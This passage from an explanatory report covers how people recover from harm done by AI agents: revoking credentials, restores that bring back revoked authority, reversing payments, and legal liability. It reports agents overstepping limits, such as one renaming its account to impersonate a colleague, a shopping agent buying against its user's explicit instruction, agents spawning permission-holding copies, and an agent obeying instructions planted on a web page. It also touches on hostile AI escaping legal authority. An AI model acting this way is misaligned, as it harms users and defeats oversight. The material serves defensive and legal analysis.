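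Faster detection would have prevented the emails but probably not the first deletion. The deletion call takes three seconds, so even an alarm that revoked the token within a minute would have come too late. A narrower scope that only let the token read orders would have prevented the deletion. But the shop would have had to choose that scope before the agent started, and it may be hard to predict what an agent will need. Booth and colleagues list this among their open questions.

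### What revocation leaves in place

Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Nobody restored the account's name. Revoking the agent's access at the end would have prevented further changes, but it would not have corrected the account's name or retracted the puzzling message to the colleague.

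Revoking an agent's credentials helps less once data has been copied. In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to get into the data of over 700 organizations through Salesloft Drift, a marketing product that connects an AI chat agent to customer databases. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that the attackers took business contacts, customer data and internal API keys. Canceling the OAuth tokens cut off that access but could not retrieve the data, and each stolen API key had to be revoked separately. People carried out this attack, but if an AI agent copied a file of keys, its owner would also have to revoke each one.

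An agent may have created accounts, keys or scheduled jobs before anyone noticed a problem. These can have their own credentials, which keep working after the administrator revokes the agent's original token. The administrator therefore has to list everything the agent's account created or changed since the misuse began, which requires logs the agent could not alter.

Revocation is harder when agents can start other agents. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, consider an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two modified copies of itself. If each copy inherits the full permission, together they can spend 200. Revoking the original's permission doesn't necessarily stop a later descendant that was offline at the time and still holds a stored copy of the permission. Zhu and Wang propose an external ledger that records each agent's parent and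 divides the budget among its descendants. A gatekeeper checks this ledger before every protected action and blocks any agent with a revoked ancestor. This protection covers only actions that pass through the gatekeeper, and it does not reverse earlier ones.

### Restoring old permissions by accident

The shop revokes the agent's tokens at 14:30, then restores the whole server to its 14:09 state to recover the orders table. If the server also stores the list of valid tokens, this restores the list from before the revocation. The agent's refresh token then works again, and its software can obtain new access tokens. Wang and colleagues mention a system called ACRFence, whose developers call this problem "authority resurrection".

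Restoring an agent's files from a backup can return a revoked token to its workspace, but the authorization server still has a record that the token is invalid. Restoring that record to its state before the revocation is more dangerous, because the server may then accept the token again.

*Beyond Memory* (2026) describes a design for long-lived agents that excludes such records from restoration. If $X_c$ is the current state, $X'$ the state after the restore and $P$ the set of protected fields, the design requires

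$$X'|_P = X_c|_P$$

A restore must leave the protected fields, which include authority, policy and revocations, unchanged. The agent can then recover last week's notes without regaining permissions revoked since then.

Zhu and Wang treat a restored agent as a new one that needs fresh authorization, even if its code is identical to the old agent's. Restoring the agent does not give back any budget the old one spent. They ran 32 test cases through two versions of their prototype, and all 64 runs gave the intended decision, 28 to allow an action and 36 to deny it. The prototype does not authenticate the programs that contact it, so the tests support the logic of the scheme more than its security in use.

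A company without such a system can do the same by hand. It can load the old copy on an isolated machine, reapply every revocation and permission change made since the copy, and only then reconnect the machine. Revoking the agent's credentials does not recover the shop's lost orders, but without it the agent may delete them again after they are restored.

Signing keys need similar care. Galluzzo and Regenscheid require organizations to destroy all copies of a retired key, including backup copies. This is difficult if the company locks its backups against deletion to protect them from a rogue agent, so it is probably better to keep signing keys out of ordinary backups.

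### How quickly organizations revoke access

The 20 minutes in the shop example may be optimistic. In a 2026 survey by Akeyless and MRA Research, 400 IT and security leaders estimated that detecting a compromised agent takes an average of 14 hours, and containing and repairing the incident takes nearly another week. Only 44% said they knew where all their agents' credentials were, and only 45% used any short-lived ones. More than 60% had already revoked or rotated an agent's credentials because they suspected exposure. The detection and repair times are managers' estimates, not measurements of actual incidents, and Akeyless sells products for this problem.

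Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* (2026), based on a survey commissioned by the security company Oasis, gives somewhat better figures. Of the organizations surveyed, 24% take more than a day to rotate or revoke a credential that may have been exposed, 30% take more than a day even to assess a serious leak, and more than 16% do not track new AI-related identities at all. In a 2026 survey by the training organization SANS, 68% of organizations detected attacks on accounts and credentials within 24 hours, but only 55% contained them in that time. That survey covered identity attacks in general, so its results may not apply to agents.

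Direct measurements of leaked credentials look much worse. GitGuardian, a company that scans code for secrets, retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and over 64% in January 2026. It also found that 77% of credentials leaked in 2025 were still valid. Verizon's 2025 breach report, quoted in ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025), put the median time to fix secrets leaked on the code-hosting site GitHub at 94 days. That is hard to reconcile with GitGuardian's results unless Verizon counted only secrets that someone eventually fixed.

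*Keys on Doormats* (2026) used nine snapshots of the public web to trace how long verified API credentials stayed visible on websites. They stayed visible for 12 months on average, and the number of active credentials fell by only 10% in the first month. These figures measure exposure better than revocation, because a credential may still work after it disappears from a page or stop working while it is still visible.

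Many of these leaks probably lasted because nobody was looking for them. A contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, left dozens of the agency's internal credentials in a public GitHub repository for almost six months before a journalist alerted it, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Lessons Learned from CISA’s Recent GitHub Leak* (2026). A company whose agent has just deleted a database has a more obvious reason to act, so the leak figures are a poor guide to how fast it would respond.

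But GitGuardian reports that teams leave exposed secrets in place because rotating them could break live systems, a problem that would also affect agents. If the shop's agent shares an API key with the checkout page, canceling the key stops both the agent and sales, so someone has to decide whether to do that while the damage continues.

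## When can a payment made by an agent be taken back?

Revoking an agent's credentials can stop its next payment, but it doesn't return money the agent has already spent. A manager at Rubrik, which sells software for reversing agents' changes to files and databases, warned in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that one-way transactions such as bank transfers are harder to undo. The added difficulty depends on the type of payment.

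Suppose Dana, who lives in the US, asks an agent to find a used camera. She gives it access to her accounts but tells it not to buy anything without asking her. The agent buys one anyway for $1,000 from an honest online shop, which ships it the next morning. The table shows what would happen if a thief had made the same payment with stolen details.

| Type of payment | Who can reverse it | Until when | Who bears a thief's $1,000 |
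|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Dana's bank, through the card network | Usually 120 days | Usually the shop |
| US bank debit | Dana's bank | 60 days after the debit, for a routine return | Usually the shop |
| Wire | The receiving bank, if it agrees | No fixed limit, but the money may be gone within hours | Dana or her bank, depending on the security checks |
| Instant transfer | The receiving bank, if it agrees | As for a wire | Usually Dana's bank |
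| Cryptocurrency or stablecoin | Only the recipient, by sending it back | No limit | Dana |

Dana is in a weaker position to recover the money when her own agent makes the payment, because she gave it access. She may bear the loss even if the agent paid by card.

### Cards and bank debits

If Dana disputes a card payment, her bank can start a chargeback, which takes the $1,000 from the shop's bank. That bank then normally takes it from the shop. The shop can contest the chargeback with evidence such as a delivery record. If the banks can't agree, the card network decides. Visa and Mastercard allow chargebacks for several reasons, including fraud, double charges, and goods that never arrived or didn't match their description. The shop usually bears the loss from online fraud, but Dana's bank bears it if the shop used 3-D Secure, a system in which the bank confirms the buyer's identity.

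US law also caps Dana's liability for unauthorized credit card use at $50. She can dispute a billing error in writing within 60 days of the first statement that shows it. But the camera arrived as described and the shop charged the agreed price, so her case depends on whether the purchase was unauthorized.

With a bank debit, the shop pulls the money from Dana's account. If she reports an error, Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, requires her bank to investigate promptly, generally within ten business days, or within 45 days if it credits her account in the meantime. The bank must correct an error within one business day of confirming it, according to the *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB).

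Dana's bank can then return the debit to the shop's bank, but its deadline for doing so can pass before her deadline for reporting the error. If the shop debits the account on March 2 and the bank sends the statement on March 31, Dana has until May 30 to report the error under Regulation E. The routine return period under the rules of Nacha, which governs these debits, ends around May 1. If she reports an unauthorized debit between those dates, her bank may owe her a refund that it can no longer recover through a routine return.

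Missing the 60-day reporting deadline mainly exposes the customer to later losses. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, gives the example of two unauthorized debits, one for $200 and a later one for $400 that occurs 61 days after the bank sent the statement. If the customer reports both the next day, they are liable for at most the $400, and only if the bank can show that an earlier report would have prevented that debit. A customer whose debit card or password is stolen owes at most $50 if they report the theft within two business days of learning of it. After that the cap rises to $500, and it does not limit liability for transfers made after the 60 days.

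### Wires and instant transfers

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted, governs most wire transfers. Regulation E, the federal rule on consumers' electronic transfers, largely excludes them. In 2025, however, a federal judge in New York let the state's attorney general pursue a claim that the statute behind Regulation E covers part of a consumer's online wire transfer.

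Dana can cancel a wire before her bank acts on it, which may give her only minutes. Once the shop's bank has accepted the payment, canceling it requires that bank's agreement. Article 4A allows this only if the order was unauthorized or a sender's mistake caused a duplicate, an excessive amount or a payment to someone not entitled to it. The second payment of the supplier's $1,200 invoice, which an agent made after a restored checkpoint, would qualify as a duplicate, but the supplier's bank could still refuse to cancel it.

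Article 4A also makes it hard for a customer to show that a wire was unauthorized. If the bank and customer agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith, the order normally counts as the customer's even if the customer never approved it. The exception is when the customer can prove that the order came neither from someone entrusted with payments nor from someone who gained access through a source the customer controlled. Dana could hardly prove this, because she gave the agent her password.

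Transfers through FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, are complete and final within seconds. Dana's bank can ask for the money back, but the receiving bank doesn't have to return it. Regulation E still protects consumers who pay this way. If a thief sent the $1,000, Dana's bank would usually have to refund her, and it would bear the loss if the receiving bank didn't return the money.

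### Access without permission

Dana gave the agent access but not permission to make this purchase. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorized if a person other than the consumer makes it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave a card, password or other "access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. If someone with access exceeds their authority, the consumer is "fully liable", according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* (2016). SHAZAM's *Reg E and Unauthorized EFT Claims* discusses a helper who takes someone's card to buy one missing ingredient and also buys a few things for themselves.

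Software complicates this because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization. If the agent is only Dana's tool, she arguably made the transfer herself. If the relevant person is the company that runs the agent, she gave that company access. She would probably lose her claim either way. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) calls the question between customer and bank "largely settled", except where the customer has told the bank that the agent is no longer authorized or the bank has breached its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, instead says the existing rules have an "uncertain application" to payments by agents.

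Goodwin seems right about an agent that holds the customer's password, but other arrangements are less clear. If the agent found the password in a file that Dana never meant to share, she could argue that she never gave the agent access. Or the agent might give the shop only her account number, which the shop could use to debit her account. Benton treats some electronic debits as involving no access device, so the exclusion might not apply, and Dana could point out that she had forbidden the purchase. She would probably also have to return the camera, since keeping it would benefit her.

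A different test applies to credit cards. Use is unauthorized only if whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder received no benefit. Apparent authority is what an outsider could reasonably infer from the cardholder's conduct. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a cardholder lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300, and an Alabama appeals court held the cardholder liable. A court could likewise hold a cardholder liable when an agent overspends on a saved card, although it might give more weight to a spending limit that the shop or bank could see.

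Fraud can change whether a payment can be taken back. Under the CFPB's guidance, if a hacker steals a customer's account details from a company she gave them to and uses them to take her money, the transfer is unauthorized because she never gave the hacker access. Suppose a thief hides instructions on a web page, and Dana's agent follows them and sends the money. The thief never had her password, so her bank could argue that a party she had authorized made the payment. In RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (2026), Abbasova asks who should bear such a loss.

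If Dana wants to stop the agent from spending, she should notify her bank as well as revoke the agent's token. Under Regulation E, her notice ends the exclusion for the agent's later transfers.

### European and British rules

The EU's second Payment Services Directive gives customers up to 13 months to report an unauthorized payment. The bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. Customers may lose up to €50 if someone used a lost or stolen card or password, and the full amount if they were grossly negligent. The UK has similar rules with a £35 limit. EU negotiators agreed on a replacement for the directive in November 2025, but the replacement does not apply yet.

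Banks must also use strong customer authentication for most online payments, with a code tied to the amount and the recipient. If a customer uses her banking app to approve a $1,000 payment to the camera shop, she has authorized it. If an agent can give this approval itself, it probably has credentials she was supposed to protect, and her bank might call that gross negligence. The bank would have to prove it, and a record of a correct login is not necessarily enough.

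Direct debits in euros are much easier to reverse. Under the main consumer scheme, customers have eight weeks to claim back even a debit they authorized, without giving a reason. If Dana had paid this way, she could get her $1,000 back even though she had given the agent access, but she might still owe the shop for the camera.

Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters trick into sending a domestic bank transfer. The limit is £85,000, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost. The rule wouldn't cover the camera purchase, because the shop did nothing fraudulent.

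### Banks and regulators on agents' mistakes

Several US banks restricted agents or changed their terms in late 2026. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) lets the bank treat requests sent through an outside AI tool as the customer's own. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that Citibank also changed its terms to treat AI transactions as approved by the customer. JPMorgan Chase blocked outside agents that logged in with customers' passwords.

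These terms can't remove consumers' rights under the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act, on which Regulation E is based. The CFPB says any contract that tries to restrict those rights violates the act. But the official comment already makes customers liable when someone they gave access does more than the customer authorized, so the new terms may change little for many consumer transfers.

Some people object to making customers pay. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney wanted AI providers to bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, also said AI developers should take responsibility for such payments. In December 2026, California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses caused by agents to customers, according to PYMNTS's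 *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

Card networks have so far kept their ordinary dispute rules for payments made by agents. Chargeflow, which sells chargeback software, reports that Visa's October 2026 rules added duties for agent platforms but no separate dispute rules for agents. Chargeflow also describes the Digital Fairness Act, a November 2026 EU proposal that would require control settings for consumers who make contracts through AI agents.

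### Signed mandates and spending limits

A bank can see that an agent spent $1,000, but it may have no record of what the customer asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), launched in 2025, is meant to supply one. It uses mandates, which are records with digital signatures that become invalid if anyone alters the record. *Agents of Commerce* describes three mandates in the original version, covering the rules for the purchase, its fulfillment and the authorization of payment. In *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate covers what the customer is buying and a linked Payment Mandate covers the payment. Each mandate has a receipt, and the parties can use the mandates as evidence in a dispute.

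In the original design, Dana could sign a mandate that let the agent buy a used camera for up to $600 by Friday. The agent would then put together an order, and the payment system would compare it with the mandate. According to PayPal, banks and networks also learn from the payment mandate that an agent is involved and whether the customer was present.

A $1,000 order should fail this check. If the payment went through anyway, Dana could show that it exceeded her limit, and the records might show who had failed to check it. If she had signed a limit of $1,200, the same records would support the shop's case. The records prove what she signed, but that may not be what she wanted if the agent drafted the mandate badly and she approved it without reading it closely. AP2's stated aim is to help payment networks establish accountability and liability, so the networks still have to decide who pays.

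Visa's Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's Agent Pay, both announced in April 2025, replace the card number with a token for a particular agent. Customers can limit the agent's spending, and the bank or network can decline a payment that exceeds the limit. If Dana had capped the token at $200, the camera purchase would have failed, although a cap doesn't prevent a bad purchase below it. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol also has agents sign their requests to shops, so that a shop can tell a recognized agent from an unknown bot.

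### Where the loss goes

A chargeback returns Dana's money but not the shop's camera. Suppose the shop bought the camera for $800, spent $20 on shipping and pays a $25 chargeback fee. If Dana gets her $1,000 back and the shop never gets the camera back, the shop has lost $845. If she sends it back at her own expense and the shop can resell it for $750, the shop's loss falls to $95. A hotel room that stood empty or a concert that is over can't be sent back.

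The chargeback has therefore compensated Dana without returning everyone to their earlier position. The shop may bear the loss even though it filled the order correctly. Payment rules usually divide losses among customers, merchants and banks, so making the agent's developer pay generally requires a contract or a legal claim.

### The DAO reversal

Cryptocurrency payments have no chargeback. If Dana's agent signs a transfer with her private key and the network confirms it, she can only ask the recipient to send the money back. The companies that issue the main dollar stablecoins, tokens meant to stay worth one dollar, can freeze tokens at a specific address. They normally do this only for thefts or court orders, so an honest shop could keep Dana's $1,000. Even when tokens are stolen, freezing them doesn't by itself return them to the victim.

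In 2016, users of the Ethereum network reversed a theft, a rare exception to the rule that payments on the network are final. The DAO was an investment fund run by code on Ethereum, and people had put in about $150 million worth of ether, the network's currency. On June 17, an attacker exploited a bug that let them withdraw money repeatedly before the code updated their balance. They moved about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million, into a separate fund. The DAO's rules prevented the attacker from taking the money out of that fund for several weeks, which gave users time to recover it.

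On July 20, most of the network switched to software that made a one-time change to the ledger. The change moved the DAO's ether, including the stolen part, to a contract from which investors could withdraw their share. It did not reverse unrelated payments made since the theft. In an informal poll beforehand, about 87% of the votes, weighted by ether held, favored the change, but the voters held only around 5% of all ether.

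Some users refused the change because they thought nobody should be able to rewrite the ledger. They kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the stolen coins. The split gave every holder coins on both networks. For a time, anyone could copy a payment from one network to the other, and some exchanges lost money this way.

The Ethereum community did not make rewriting the ledger a regular remedy. In November 2017, a user accidentally disabled code that controlled about 514,000 ether, and a proposal to recover it failed to win enough support. Someone whose agent has misspent $1,000 has no realistic chance of getting a network to rewrite its ledger.

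## What can the law put right after an agent causes harm?

A person whose agent has misspent $1,000 can sometimes ask a court to make someone else bear the loss. Courts can rarely put everything back as it was, but they can cancel a contract, order someone to return property, award money, or issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it.

Suppose a US property manager uses an AI agent to arrange repairs and clearances. The agent confuses two apartments and sends a clearance crew to the home of a tenant, Luis, while he is away. The crew throws out his furniture and sells his bicycle to a neighbor. It also takes his computer, which holds the only copy of his family photos, to a recycler, who wipes it.

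### What each remedy restores

Luis can probably get the bicycle back even if the neighbor paid for it honestly, because the crew never owned it and so could not transfer ownership. He would be worse off if he had left the bicycle at a shop for repair and the shop's sales agent had sold it by mistake. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a customer who buys in good faith from a dealer usually becomes the owner, even if someone else had entrusted the item to that dealer. Luis could then claim only money from the shop.

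He needs damages for the furniture. In tort, the law of wrongs such as negligence, damages are meant to put the victim where they would have been without the wrong. In contract, they are meant to put the victim where they would have been if the contract had been properly performed, which can include lost profit. Courts often value used furniture at its resale price, which may not be enough to replace it, and damages cannot restore the photos.

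Canceling a contract, which lawyers call rescission, comes closer to restoring the original situation because each side returns what it received. Suppose the manager's agent offers an apartment for $190 a month instead of $1,900, and an applicant signs. A US court may let the manager cancel if the applicant knew or should have known that the price was a mistake. If the agent had offered $1,750, the manager would probably have to honor that price.

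Software makes it harder to establish who knew of a mistake. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price and that the exchange had reversed the next day. Because the software that profited only followed its programmer's instructions, the majority looked at what he knew when he wrote it, and found that he had not known of any mistake. The trades therefore stood, and the exchange had broken its contract by reversing them. This test fits language-model agents badly because nobody writes their offers in advance. A court might look instead at what the company running the agent knew.

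### Irreparable harm

A court may take years to award damages. In the meantime it can issue a preliminary injunction, but usually only if the person asking for it faces irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not adequately compensate for later. If an agent wrecks a delivery van beyond repair, the loss is irreversible but not irreparable in this sense, because the owner can buy another van with the damages. Driving away a company's customers with an agent's messages may cause irreparable harm even if they all come back one day, because it may be impossible to calculate what the company lost.

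When money can repair the harm, a court can afford to wait until it has heard the evidence. When money can't, waiting may leave the final judgment with nothing to protect. But an early order can also hurt a defendant who turns out to be in the right. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), Judge Richard Posner put the trade-off into a formula. A court should grant the injunction if

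$$P \times H_p > (1-P) \times H_d$$

where $P$ is the chance that the plaintiff wins at trial, $H_p$ is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the court refuses, and $H_d$ is the irreparable harm to the defendant if it grants the order.

Suppose a shop asks a court to order a rival to stop its agent from copying the shop's customer list. The shop has a 40% chance of winning the case and would suffer $500,000 of irreparable harm without the order, while the order would do $100,000 of irreparable harm to the rival. The court should grant the order, because 40% of $500,000 ($200,000) is more than 60% of $100,000 ($60,000). If damages could later repair all but $50,000 of the shop's harm, the $200,000 would fall to $20,000 and the court should refuse. Judges seldom have such numbers, and most courts weigh a list of factors instead.

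An injunction mainly keeps the harm from spreading. A court can order a rival to stop copying a customer list and delete it, but the rival's salespeople may still remember the best customers.

### Who answers for an agent

Nobody can sue an AI agent, because the law does not treat it as a person and it has no assets to pay damages. The possible defendants are the user who gave the instructions, the business that deployed the agent, the developer that built it, and the platform that hosted or sold it. Luis would start with the property manager, because it chose to let the agent send crews without a check and is easier to identify than the developer.

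British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a similar claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website had wrongly suggested that travelers could apply for a bereavement fare after booking. Moffatt claimed $880 (Canadian). According to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability* (2024), the airline suggested in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt about $650 plus interest and fees.

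Business Law Today notes that this was not a court decision and does not bind other tribunals. The chatbot also only answered questions. Still, a business that has given its agent the power to act would find it even harder to deny responsibility for the results. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred a related defense. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, but they can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the harm.

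Luis has no contract with the developer, so he would have to show negligence or a defective product. US courts have not settled when software counts as a product. The platform is usually the hardest to hold liable, unless it controlled what the agent did or made promises about it.

### Errors in automated dealings

A contract made by an agent generally binds the person using the agent. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that every US state except New York has adopted, recognizes contracts made by "electronic agents" even if no human reviewed their actions. Its official comments compare such programs to tools and hold the user of a tool responsible for the results.

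Section 10 makes an exception for some mistakes. Suppose Luis orders a new chair from a store's automated sales agent and types 11 instead of 1. Under the version in the Arizona Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, he can cancel if the store's agent gave him no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. He must also notify the store promptly, take reasonable steps to return the chairs, and not have used or benefited from them. A store cannot remove this right through its terms, as the Maine Legislature's *Effect of change or error* states. But a store can avoid most such claims by asking customers to review and confirm their orders.

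The right is much less useful if Luis's own AI agent types the 11. Section 10 refers to an error "made by the individual" in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, and a court might decide that Luis himself made none. The right also does not help a store whose agent sells a $400 chair for $4. Luis and the store would both have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

Another part of section 10 may suit companies whose agents trade with each other, but it applies only if they agreed beforehand on a way to check for errors. Suppose a buyer and a seller agree that the seller will repeat each order back for confirmation. An order for 100 chairs then arrives as 1,000, and the seller skips the confirmation. The buyer can cancel the order if it followed the procedure and the seller would have caught the error by doing the same.

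### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

The most prominent US case about an AI agent's actions so far concerns access to Amazon's website. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional agent called the Assistant. To shop on Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity that it did not allow this. It also objected that the Assistant did not identify itself, which made the Assistant harder to block.

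In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and its California equivalent. A district court granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended and then vacated it on August 4. The statute punishes anyone who "accesses" a computer without authorization. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote that Perplexity's Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On the evidence so far, the person accessing Amazon was the user, and Perplexity's servers never connected to Amazon's.

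The judges also found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak. Amazon said the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery option, which could spoil customers' experience of the store. Smith contrasted this with an earlier case in which customs officers detained goods already promised to customers, so the threat to the seller's goodwill was obvious. Amazon also warned of security risks, but only one of its expert's examples involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon.

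The decision gives little guidance on who must pay when an agent buys the wrong thing. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and whether evidence of greater control over the Assistant would change the result. They added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left its ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the district court on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals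 judges.

Around the same time, Amazon blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, without a court order after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. A company that can recognize an agent's traffic can block that traffic much faster than it can get an injunction.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed that date from December 9. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update could bring one under the new directive. A software update would generally count as substantial if it changes the product's performance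 or purpose in an unforeseen way and also creates or increases a hazard. Routine updates to an agent probably don't qualify, but giving it new tools might.

Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is excluded. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its ability to keep learning when they judge this. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for harm from that behavior.

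The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for certain kinds of damage. The table assumes that a defect in an agent caused each loss.

| What the agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Deletes a family's only copy of its photos | Yes |
| Deletes photos that the family can download again for free | Normally there is no loss to compensate |
| Corrupts files that a freelancer uses both privately and for work | No |
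| Deletes a company's customer database | No |
| Publishes someone's medical records | No, but data protection law may give them a claim |
| Spends €900 on an unwanted camera | No, because the loss is purely financial |

In the EU, Luis could therefore claim compensation for his photos as well as his furniture if he proved a defect. The company whose database was deleted would have to rely on its contract or on national law, and companies like it are probably the more common victims of faulty agents.

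EU countries had until December 9, 2026 to pass national laws putting the directive into effect. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In a country that misses the deadline, a victim cannot simply sue a private company under the directive itself, but judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

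### What claimants can collect

Suppose the property manager pays Luis $12,000 and tries to recover it from the agent's developer. If $p$ is the chance of winning, $L$ the loss, $C$ the contract's liability cap, $A$ the amount the developer can pay and $k$ the legal costs the manager won't get back, it can expect to recover

$$p \times \min(L, C, A) - k$$

Software vendors often cap their liability at the fees from the past year. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, for example, set the cap at the greater of the past 12 months' fees or $100. Under such a cap, if the manager paid $3,600 in fees, has a 60% chance of winning and would spend $1,500 on the case, it can expect to net $660. Luis never agreed to the cap, so it would not limit his claim against the developer. The European Union directive also forbids contracts that limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person.

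The 60% may be optimistic because the manager has to prove what caused the error. The developer could blame the manager's instructions, an out-of-date address list or another company's scheduling tool. Running the agent again may not reproduce the mistake, and the developer may hold the most useful logs. EU courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence once a claim is plausible. According to Reed Smith, courts can also presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, though the manufacturer can rebut this. The manufacturer may also avoid liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although Finland does not allow this defense.

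If the developer is abroad, the manager may have to sue there or persuade a foreign court to enforce a US judgment. EU consumers have an easier route when a manufacturer is outside the EU, because they can claim against its importer or authorized representative or, if there is neither, a company that handles its warehousing and shipping. But there may be no such company when an agent is sold over the internet.

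A defendant may also be unable to pay. If the manager went bankrupt before paying and its ordinary creditors received ten cents on the dollar, Luis would get $1,200. The EU directive allows, but does not require, member states to set up compensation schemes for such cases. Insurance could cover some of the loss, but in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

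### Does liability deter the agent?

Liability falls on people and companies, so it affects an agent only through what they do in response. The property manager might require a person to approve each clearance, the developer might retrain the model, or either might withdraw the agent. After the Moffatt decision, Ars Technica reported that Air Canada's chatbot seemed to have disappeared from the airline's website, though the airline may have had other reasons to remove it.

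Holding the manager liable can work well against mistakes, because the agent doesn't need to understand the law. Suppose the agent handles 500 clearances a year for the manager and sends crews to the wrong apartment twice, causing $12,000 in damage each time. A human check would cost $5,000 a year and prevent that $24,000 in damage, so the manager would add the check if it expected to pay for all the damage. If only one victim in ten recovered anything, the manager would expect to pay $2,400 and might not add the check. Obstacles to recovery therefore also weaken deterrence.

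The prospect of a lawsuit would deter an agent from defecting only if the agent foresaw that its action might lead to one, foresaw that the lawsuit might lead someone to retrain or withdraw it, and wanted to avoid that. Few lawsuits are likely to have this effect. Moffatt waited about 15 months between the booking and the decision, and companies now often replace a model sooner than that. Retraining after a lawsuit may make the next version behave better, but that is more like repairing the agent than deterring it.

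### Legal duties and rights for AI systems

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter propose that AI agents should have legal duties even if they have no rights and are not legal persons. Developers would have to design agents to refuse orders to break certain laws. One reason is that an agent might carry out an illegal order that a human employee might refuse for fear of prison. The proposal relies mainly on training and on controls over which agents people may deploy, so it does not depend on agents fearing fines or prison. But it does need reliable training, which developers don't yet know how to guarantee.

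Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that advanced AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A system that owns nothing and that people can switch off at will has little to lose by acting against them. Being able to trade would give it a reason to keep cooperating, and owning property would give it assets that a court could seize.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant objected to legal personhood for AI in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017). They feared that companies would use artificial persons to avoid liability, leaving victims with claims against defendants that had no money. The European Parliament suggested considering an "electronic person" status for robots that year, but over 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter and the European Commission did not adopt it. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against recognizing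 AI systems as legal persons.

Compulsory insurance or a minimum amount of capital could address the worry that defendants would be unable to pay damages. Deciding whom to punish would be harder when a developer can copy, merge or retrain the system that caused the harm. Letting systems own property could also make a hostile one more dangerous, because it could buy computing power or pay people to help it. A system would value its contracts only while it expected courts to be able to enforce them, so this incentive would be weakest if it had a chance to escape their authority.

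## How well has recovery worked when deployed agents did damage?

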